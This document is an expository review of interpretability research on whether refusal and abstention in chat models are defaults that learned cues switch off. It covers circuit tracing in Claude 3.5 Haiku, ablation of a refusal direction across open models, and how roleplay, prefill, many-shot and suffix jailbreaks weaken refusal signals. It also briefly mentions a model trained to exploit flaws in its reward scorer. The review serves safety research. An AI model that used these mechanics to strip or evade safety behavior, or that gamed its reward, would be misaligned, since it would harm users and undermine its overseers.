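# Safety behaviors as defaults that learned cues can switch off

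## What it means for a safety behavior to be a default

A chat model is a language model trained to converse as a helpful assistant. Chat models usually decline requests they judge harmful, such as helping with a burglary, which is called refusal. They also usually decline questions they don't have the answer to, which is called abstention. Both behaviors depend on context. A model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request is part of a story, and a model that admits ignorance about one person may invent facts about another whose name is familiar.

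One explanation is that declining is the model's default, meaning what it does when nothing in the context pushes it to do otherwise, and that training has also produced cues that switch the default off. A cue is a property of the context, such as a known name, a framing or a run of examples, that changes whether the model follows the default. Alternatively, the model may never detect the harm, or another tendency may be stronger than the refusal. These explanations all look alike in a transcript of the conversation.

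### From text prediction to an assistant

To build a chat model, developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. The network must always guess a next token, even when the preceding text doesn't determine it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this pressure to guess as a basic cause of hallucination, in which a model states invented facts.

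Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate example conversations and reward it for replies that people or other models rate highly. According to Kauvar's *Circuit Vignette*, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default. The model receives each conversation in a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses marker tokens to separate the user's message from the reply.

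A single model can show the effect of this layout. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, an unfinished sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the chat template, the model continued with pickleball, a plausible guess about an unknown person. When the question came as a user's message, the model's reply was an apology for having no definite record of such an athlete.

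Models can refuse harmful requests before any post-training. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90 percent and 3 percent. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had. The post reports a contrary result for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT and so cannot contain its refusals. Newer base models may therefore have learned some of their refusals by imitating earlier assistants.

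### Looking inside a model

All the models discussed here are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work at position $i$ as two additions:

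$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a token.

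Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a separate dictionary that re-expresses the activations as features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. A feature has an encoder vector, and its activity depends on how closely the residual stream lines up with that vector; below a threshold, the feature is inactive. It also has a decoder vector, which is added to the residual stream in proportion to the feature's activity. If one feature's decoder vector points against another's encoder vector, activity in the first lowers activity in the second. The idea that a cue can switch off a safety behavior depends on this effect, called inhibition.

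Other studies look for directions without using a dictionary. They average the activations over one set of prompts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. Doing this with harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push behavior one way. Ablation removes a feature or direction to see what depends on it. For a unit direction $\hat{r}$, the edit is $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, which removes only the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$.

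A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations without changing them. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

Much of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some present the request as part of a role or a story. A prefill attack sets the first words of the model's reply. Many-shot jailbreaking places many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real one. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer under an attack.

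### Two senses of "default"

Refusal is a default in the behavioral sense if a model refuses plain harmful requests, and models vary in how often they do. The eight chat models that Cao and colleagues started from complied with between 0.7 and 24.3 percent of such requests. Small changes in what the user asks for can matter more than the choice of model. The research organization FAR.AI reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime, yet many readily complied when asked to persuade other people to commit one.

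Saying that declining is a default in the circuit is a stronger claim. It means that the features that promote declining are active as soon as a conversation is under way, before the model has detected any harm or gap in its knowledge, and that something has to turn them down before the model can answer. Some train brakes work this way, with springs that clamp the wheels until air pressure releases them, while a car's brakes do nothing until the driver presses the pedal. You can't tell which kind of brake a vehicle has by seeing it stand still, and you can't tell whether declining is a default in the circuit just by seeing a model decline.

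Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains from answering unless something switches the abstention off, because the chat format itself activates "can't answer" features. Its refusals depend more on what the request contains. Features for particular kinds of harm activate features for harmful requests, and these trigger the refusal. High refusal rates are therefore poor evidence that a refusal signal is on by default.

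### Three designs that look alike from outside

A model might refuse a plainly stated harmful request but comply when the same request is framed a certain way. At least three internal designs would produce this behavior.

Under *inhibited refusal*, a refusal signal is on in every conversation, and the framing activates features that inhibit it. Under *missed recognition*, no refusal signal is on by default. The model has to detect harm to trigger one, and the framing prevents that detection. Under *outweighed refusal*, the model detects the harm and the refusal signal keeps its full strength, but the framing strengthens a competing drive to continue until it outweighs the refusal signal.

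*Jailbroken* (2023) attributed jailbreaks to two flaws in safety training that resemble two of these ideas. "Mismatched generalization", which is similar to missed recognition, occurs when a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. "Competing objectives", which is close to outweighed refusal, occurs when goals conflict, such as following instructions and avoiding harm.

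In an invented example, a model refuses whenever its refusal drive exceeds its compliance drive. A plain harmful request produces a refusal drive of 3 and a compliance drive of 1, so the model refuses. Adding the framing could make it comply in three ways. Under inhibited refusal, the cue subtracts 2.5 from the refusal drive, leaving 0.5 against a compliance drive of 1. Under missed recognition, the refusal drive stays at 0 and the compliance drive is still 1. Under outweighed refusal, the refusal drive is still 3, but the compliance drive rises to 4.

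With the same numbers, some common experiments give the same result under every design. If a researcher steers the model by adding 2 to the refusal drive on the framed request, the scores become 2.5 against 1, 2 against 1 and 5 against 4, so the model refuses under every design. If the researcher instead sets the refusal drive to 0 on the plain request, the model complies under every design. Both results would show that the refusal signal affects the outcome, but not what the framing did to that signal.

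A model can also combine these designs. If a framing lowers the refusal drive by 1.2 to 1.8 and raises the compliance drive by 1 to 2, the model complies, though neither change would have been enough alone. The designs can also operate one after another within a single reply. In a jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced, a word puzzle hid the dangerous topic, and the features for harmful requests were at first barely active. Even after they became active, the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence delayed the refusal. The effect also varies by attack. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a persona framing lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal, whereas disguising the request as code lowered both.

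In a hybrid case, detected harm might trigger a refusal feature that the framing then inhibits. The inhibition would be real, but refusal would not be a default, because there would be no standing signal to inhibit. To show a default in the circuit, a researcher also has to establish that the refusal features receive input in conversations that contain no harm, and identify what inhibits them when the model answers an ordinary question.

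### Tests that tell the designs apart

Four tests separate the designs, though no single one of them is enough.

| Test | Inhibited refusal | Missed recognition | Outweighed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal feature fall when the cue is present? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the feature's input still drive it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does strengthening the cue's features, with the prompt unchanged, bring compliance? | Yes, and the refusal feature falls | Only if those features block recognition | Yes, while the refusal feature stays high |
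| Does the cue have the same effect in a base model? | No, or only weakly | Possibly, since a disguise can mislead a base model too | Yes |

The easiest test is to measure whether a safety feature weakens, but the result depends on the feature and token position measured. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones. When a roleplay framing succeeded, the internal difference between the two stayed strong at the request but weakened a few tokens later, where the reply begins. Researchers who examined only the request would have missed this weakening and might have concluded that the refusal was intact but outweighed by a rival drive.

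Other attacks do not weaken the refusal signal. *JailbreakLens* (2024) measured attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and found that under one optimized attack the refusal signal did not decrease, while an affirmation signal rose from about −0.02 to 0.98. Even when the refusal signal does fall, that may not be why the model complies. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks weakened representations of harmfulness in most of the models it examined, but the jailbreaks that weakened them most did not have the highest success rates.

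When a feature does fall, the next step is to find out whether it has lost its input or whether something is holding it down. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that roughly 99 percent of features are inactive on any given prompt, and that standard tools treat all of them alike. They propose two measurements for a feature $f$ on a prompt $P$:

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar{r}(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar{a}_s(P)$$

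The drive $\alpha$ is the match between the feature's encoder vector $e_f$ and the average residual stream $\bar{r}$. The suppression $\gamma$ adds up the average activity $\bar{a}_s$ of every active feature $s$ that inhibits $f$, each weighted by the strength $w$ of its connection. A silent feature counts as suppressed if it has positive drive and active suppressors, and as idle if it has no drive. However, suppressors act by writing to the same residual stream, so their effect is already subtracted from $\alpha$, which therefore understates the drive most where suppression is strongest.

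Strengthening the cue's effect inside the model tests whether it causes refusal to weaken. Swain and Dutta kept refused prompts unchanged and amplified only the features that suppress a given safety feature. The safety feature's activity fell and harmful compliance rose, which did not happen when they amplified random features. This is good evidence that inhibition can be enough to weaken refusal, at least for requests related to that safety feature. The reverse experiment is weaker evidence that refusal is a default that cues switch off. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal by undoing the changes that roleplay had made to the model's internal states at the start of the reply, which shows that those states influence the outcome. But a large enough push toward refusal can also overcome a rival drive, as in the invented example.

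Testing an attack on a base model can help show whether it acts on anything specific to safety. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied prefill attacks by blocking the early reply's attention to the prefilled words. In a base model without safety training, this reduced the share of harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64. The prefilled words therefore influenced the text even where there was little refusal to switch off, which favors the explanation that prefill attacks work through a general tendency to continue the given text.

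This comparison is stronger evidence when the base model refuses less, and the base models that refused 48 percent of harmful requests already refused often. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a clearer case in OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. Post-training built most of OLMo-3's refusal mechanism. The base model's nearest equivalent of a refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the finished chat model's, where 1 would mean the same direction and a matched random comparison gave at most about 0.07.

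### Failing open and failing closed

Engineers call a safeguard fail-open if it allows an action when part of the safeguard stops working, and fail-closed if it blocks the action. The spring-loaded train brake is fail-closed because a burst air hose stops the train. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) applies these terms to refusal and classifies current models as fail-open. Ablating a single refusal direction sharply raised the attack success rate in all four models tested. Six jailbreaks also each lowered activity along that direction, by as much as 83 percent.

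Even when a safeguard is a default in the circuit, whether it fails closed depends on which part fails. If a model has a standing refusal signal and loses the features that inhibit it, the signal stays on and the model over-refuses, meaning it declines harmless requests. If the model loses the signal itself, nothing is left to stop a harmful answer. If refusal is instead triggered by detected harm, losing the detector alone is enough to let a harmful request through.

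## Circuit tracing of abstention and refusal in one model

Lindsey and colleagues found through circuit tracing that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention is on by default and detected harm triggers refusal.

### How an attribution graph is made

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper that tried it on an 18-layer model. Researchers first build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which interpretable features replace the MLPs. The copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features. Because the copy is imperfect, researchers add error nodes for each prompt to make up the difference from the original. They keep the original attention layers, recording which earlier tokens each head draws on in the original model and holding that pattern fixed.

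The researchers can then calculate how much each active feature adds to or subtracts from every later feature and every candidate next word, which gives them a map called an attribution graph. A full graph is too large to read, so they remove the parts with little influence on the output and manually group features with related meanings. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

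Every graph needs a check like that swap, because it describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues set a group of features in the original model to some multiple of its usual activity and see what changes. Part of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph. For this reason, they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

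The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. These cases can show that a mechanism exists in the model, but not how often the model uses it.

### The "can't answer" features

In the graph for the question about Michael Batkin, the unknown athlete, two competing pathways affect the first word of the reply. Features for sport raise the probability of naming a sport, while a stronger pathway raises the probability of an apology. This stronger pathway runs through a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labeled "can't answer". In other conversations, these features are active when the assistant challenges a question's premise or says it lacks information.

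The "can't answer" features receive input both directly from the chat format and from "unknown name" features. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default for names, because a generic feature for first names helps activate them. The model therefore treats a name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

The researchers then asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". This time the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. The graph showed them receiving negative input from features specific to Jordan and from "known answer" features, which are active when a user asks about something the model probably has information on. Leaving out thresholds and many smaller connections, the two graphs come down to

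$$c = b + u - k$$

where $c$ is the activity of the "can't answer" features, $b$ the input from the chat format, $u$ the input from an unfamiliar name and $k$ the inhibition from "known answer" features. Abstention is a default because $b$ is there in every conversation. For Jordan, $u$ is small and $k$ is large enough to cancel $b$.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing one group of features at a time while leaving the question alone.

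| Question about | Features changed | Multiple | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | Chess, 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | Chess, 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | Apology 54%, basketball 34% |
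| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | Basketball, 99% |

The second row is the best evidence for inhibition. The question was still about an unknown person, but when the researchers amplified the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features fell to about a third of their usual level or less, and the model guessed. Weakening the "known answer" features on the Jordan question replaced a confident answer with words that suggest uncertainty.

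The last row doesn't fit the explanation that unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features. If they did, amplifying the "unknown name" features should have produced an apology. The model gave no apology before the intervention broke it, and the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8 percent. The inhibition from Jordan's name may have been too strong to overcome, or the graph may attribute the effects of other features to the "unknown name" features.

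The size of the interventions is also a problem. At five to twenty times normal activity, they take the model well outside its ordinary range and may act through connections that normally matter little. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the features they identified capture only part of the mechanism.

The fourth row doesn't show how much effect the chat format has by itself. A multiple of −20 pushes strongly in the opposite direction, which could outweigh $b$ as well. Setting the "unknown name" features to zero would be more informative, because any remaining $c$ would then come from the chat format.

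The claim that the "can't answer" features are active for "any" chat prompt rests on connections in a few graphs. A more direct test is to count how many prompts activate a feature. Lindsey and colleagues did this in another model, which its developers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format.

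### When a familiar name is enough

The same circuit may explain some invented facts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it apologized for having no reliable information, and the "known answer" features were inactive. When they raised these features to five times their reference activity, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times, it credited him with a nonexistent work on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

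The model made a similar mistake without any intervention when asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to name a paper.

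Familiarity with the name seems to be the cue that switches abstention off. When the name is familiar, the model usually has the requested fact, but not always. Once abstention is off, the model produces the most plausible answer it can, and a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a famous deep learning researcher.

This is one example, and the features involved were only weakly active. The intervention also produced an odd apology, in which the model asked which field the user meant and added that Karpathy had written many influential papers. The intervention therefore made the model decline again, but the model did not accurately state what it lacked.

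### Familiarity and abstention in open models

Earlier work on open models had found features of this kind. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 2, a family of models whose internals Google makes available. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They then searched existing dictionaries for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other.

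Features for known and unknown entities appeared mostly in the middle layers, and the best ones worked across all four kinds of entity. A "known" feature responded to the film title "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" feature responded to the made-up title "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues next put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which abstained on some of them without intervention. Steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention to almost 100 percent for every kind of entity, while steering with the "known" feature lowered it only slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights cut abstention sharply. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

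The reverse was true in Claude, where the "known answer" features had a large effect and the "unknown name" features couldn't bring about abstention. The effect sizes aren't comparable because the two studies steered on different scales; Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the whole residual stream. But the removal experiment, which takes away $u$ and leaves $b$ in place, is close to the test missing for Claude. If the chat format alone could sustain abstention, much of it should have survived the removal. Instead it fell sharply, which suggests that abstention in Gemma 2 2B depends mostly on a signal that the entity is unfamiliar. This makes it look more like a triggered behavior than a standing one.

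Steering with the "unknown" feature also reduced the attention of certain heads in Gemma 2 to the name. These heads carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The model may therefore abstain partly because the fact doesn't reach that position.

The dictionaries came from the base model, yet their features controlled abstention in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. On this reading, the model learns to recognize familiar names during pretraining, and chat training connects that recognition to abstention.

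If so, models with different post-training could recognize unfamiliar names equally well but respond to them very differently. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found this pattern in twelve chat models from four families, using questions about Polish people and places. Probes could tell real names from invented ones in every family, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, abstained without intervention. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers instead, and only 16 percent of its answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of entities.

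In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka both raised and lowered abstention by moving along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Moving toward unfamiliarity raised the abstention rate on well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent, and moving toward familiarity lowered the rate on unknown entities from 73 percent to zero. This two-way result is cleaner than in either earlier study. It shows that familiarity controls abstention in this model, but not that the signal is on by default.

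*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a smaller experiment, reused the Batkin example. Boosting Jordan's features on Batkin's name made basketball the top prediction, but raised its probability only from 3.4 to 12.5 percent. Jordan's features also carry information about basketball, so the change may have little to do with switching off abstention.

Abstention rates also vary widely between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 62.9 percent for a Llama model and 1.7 percent for a Qwen model on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. A default "can't answer" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore weak evidence of one in another developer's model.

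### Refusal starts from detected harm

To study refusal, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either product alone, but not for the combination. In the graph, the names of the two products activate features for the danger of mixing them. These danger features, together with features for the chat format, activate general "harmful request" features, which then activate refusal features. The refusal features raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of Claude's apology.

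Lindsey and colleagues suppressed three parts of this chain, one at a time. When they suppressed the danger features, the refusal features stopped activating and the model wrote the advertisement. It added a warning only after its own text had mentioned both products. With the "harmful request" features suppressed, it wrote something closer to a public safety notice, because it still represented the specific danger. With the chat-format features suppressed, it opened with a warning instead of its standard refusal.

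The first of these results shows a difference between refusal and abstention, because the chat format alone did not keep the refusal features active once the danger features were gone. The third shows that the format still contributes to refusal. It seems to do so only in combination with detected harm, whereas in the abstention circuit it activates the "can't answer" features directly.

In the refusal circuit, features for the assistant role and for refusal inhibit features for warning the user, which is why removing the chat format led the model to give a warning. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that post-training reinforced the standard apology so strongly that it suppresses a warning that would otherwise have been appropriate.

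Features for other kinds of harm feed into the same general features. Lindsey and colleagues traced connections that hold across prompts and found features for assassination, criminals and blackmail upstream of a "harmful request" feature. These specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond mostly to chats in which a user asks for something harmful. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly contributed to refusal and fell into loose groups, which suggests that no single direction fully describes the mechanism.

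Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues propose that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that post-training then connects them to a general "harmful request" signal. The dictionary result is limited evidence for this, because a dictionary's features mostly represent what is common in its training text. Assistant refusals are rare in pretraining text, so the dictionaries could miss refusal features that the model has. Some base models also refuse a good share of harmful requests even without post-training.

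*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* offers some support from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open chat model. It examined three borderline requests that the model normally answers and identified, for each one, features that represented relevant concepts and could trigger a refusal. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, one of these features represented infectious disease.

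This evidence suggests that refusal is triggered by particular requests rather than on by default, but it doesn't rule out a default. Attribution graphs show active features and can't explain why an inactive feature stayed inactive. The researchers found the "can't answer" default by comparing a question the model declined with one it answered, and looking for what suppressed the "can't answer" features in the second case. The refusal study has no counterpart to the Jordan graph, which traced the answered question, so a weak default refusal signal that ordinary requests inhibit could have gone unnoticed.

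### A disguised request

If detected harm triggers refusal, hiding the harm should prevent refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found this in the jailbreak that disguised a dangerous word as a puzzle. The model began its reply with the solved word without having recognized the request. In the graph, separate features each contributed a few letters to the output, and the model never combined them into a representation of the word's meaning. It also had about a one in ten chance of misspelling the word, as expected if it was assembling the word in pieces.

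Just after the model wrote the word, the two most relevant harm features were still only about 30 and 10 percent as active as they were on the plain version of the request. Features for the dangerous object and for a request for instructions were both active, but the model had not connected them into a request for instructions about that object.

To test this, the researchers activated a feature that represents making the object right after the word appeared. The "harmful request" features became more active, and the model refused immediately. Activating features for the object in general, even very strongly, raised the probability of a refusal to only 6 percent. To refuse, the model needed to represent the harmful act, not just the topic. This is good evidence that the model had failed to recognize the request as harmful, because the refusal circuit worked as soon as it received the missing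 input.

The model supplied that input itself when it restated the request in its reply. The features for making the object then rose to about 80 percent of their usual level, but the chance of refusal at that point was still only about 5 percent. The model continued its sentence and refused at the start of the next one.

The graph can't fully explain why the end of the sentence mattered. Features that mark a new sentence seemed to help start the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero while holding the attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, but more directly. When they also let the attention patterns change, the model kept complying. The important step therefore runs through attention, which the method treats as fixed.

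### Harm as a cue that blocks an answer

Later work on the same model, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes as preliminary, did trace part of an attention mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a set with two options per question. When a statement of harmful intent preceded each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. The model didn't openly refuse, so a user would see only a wrong answer.

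The model still represented which option was correct, since a "correct answer" feature remained more active on the right option in about 93 percent of cases. Normally, certain attention heads attend to that option and carry it forward to the reply. When the prompt stated a harmful intent, a feature that Anthropic called "refuse-and-redirect" interacted with features for detected harm and made these heads attend less to the correct option. Suppressing the "refuse-and-redirect" feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 percent.

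Here answering is the default, and detected harm is the cue that interferes with it. Abstention works the other way around, since the model declines by default and a familiar name switches that off. As in the bleach and ammonia case, the safety behavior depends on the model detecting harm. The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements, so the effect comes from post-training, although Anthropic leaves open whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

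The explanation does not fully account for the role of harm detection. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81 percent. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm across many layers, so turning off one feature would leave the rest of the assessment in place.

### What the two behaviors share

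In Claude, abstention and refusal differ in what activates them, but they may have more in common later in the model's computation. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: a question the model can't answer, an answerable version of it, a harmful request, and a harmless version of that request. They used chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, along with versions they had trained further to abstain and refuse.

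For each behavior, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the declined prompts and their matched controls. At the layer where the two differences were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, so abstention and refusal share much of one direction. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable from answerable questions with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on the questions separated the requests with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not far above chance. Signals specific to one behavior became distinct mainly in the last layers, where the directions for abstention favored words about availability and those for refusal favored words about law and privacy.

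Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason. That is compatible with Claude's two circuits, since a signal that is on by default and one that is triggered could both feed a common stage. But a direction obtained by subtraction can't show which kind of signal produced it, because the difference between a declined prompt and an answered one looks the same whether harm switched the signal on in the declined prompt or a known answer switched it off in the answered one.

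## Experiments that remove the refusal direction

Circuit tracing follows individual features through one model and needs a feature dictionary, which few models have. In a less demanding test, researchers treat refusal as a single direction in the residual stream, remove that direction, and check whether the model still refuses. Arditi and colleagues did this in June 2024 with 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

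### Finding and removing the direction

For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream $x$ at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply begins. At each layer $l$ and token position $i$, they subtracted one average from the other, a method called difference-in-means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

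This gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. Using 32 more instructions of each kind, the researchers chose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little change to the model's other behavior. They then tested this direction, $r$, with two edits. Addition puts $r$ into the residual stream at one layer, so that $x' = x + r$. Ablation removes the component along $\hat{r}$ ($r$ scaled to length 1) at every layer and token, so the model cannot represent anything along that direction.

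Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. If harmful requests average $(4, 5)$ and harmless ones $(1, 1)$, then $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new harmful request at $(5, 5)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ along $\hat{r}$. Ablation subtracts $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. A harmless request at $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2, so ablation subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and also leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, making the two requests indistinguishable. Adding $r$ to the harmless request instead moves it from $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 5)$, where the harmful one was. A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, so after ablation the two requests still differ in many other ways, and the model can still write about the right topic.

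Before any edit, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the refusal direction lowered their refusal rates and led them to give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation did little damage to other abilities. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, all but two of the models scored within the margin of error of their original results. Accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA categories, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse, so the drop may be part of the loss of refusal.

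Removing the refusal direction had less effect on Llama 2 when the model also received its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. After ablation, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of requests without the system prompt and 22.6 percent with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording did not fully explain the gap. Some of Llama 2's refusals therefore seem to arise without the removed direction.

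### What removal says about ordinary prompts

The two edits show that refusal in these models depends heavily on the direction and that pushing activations along it is enough to cause refusal. As in the earlier example with refusal and compliance drives, the edits don't show what a jailbreak does to the signal in an unmodified model.

Ablation also cannot show whether refusal is on by default. Suppose every conversation contributed 2 units along the direction and detected harm added 3 more. The average would be 5 for harmful conversations and 2 for harmless ones, and the difference would be 3, the same as if there were no default signal. Ablation then sets the component to zero, which removes both the default 2 units and the 3 added by detected harm.

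To find out what a prompt does, researchers have to measure activity along the refusal direction in an unmodified model. Arditi and colleagues did this for one adversarial suffix, a string found by an optimizer that made Qwen 1.8B comply when appended to a harmful request. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix lowered activity along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high.

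With the adversarial suffix present, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended less to the harmful instruction and more to the suffix. The refusal signal seems to have weakened because it received less information about the instruction, which is closer to a failure to recognize harm than to inhibition of refusal. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, and an optimized string may work differently from a story or a persona.

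### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the "refusal direction" might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes refusal with harmfulness. It can also include differences in topic. Young (2026) compares refusal removal across open models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and cites Petrov's finding that using harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction.

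Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared the model's activations on requests it handled wrongly (harmful ones it accepted and harmless ones it refused) with its activations on requests it handled correctly. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they resembled accepted harmless ones. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness at the first position and its decision to accept or refuse at the second.

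Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

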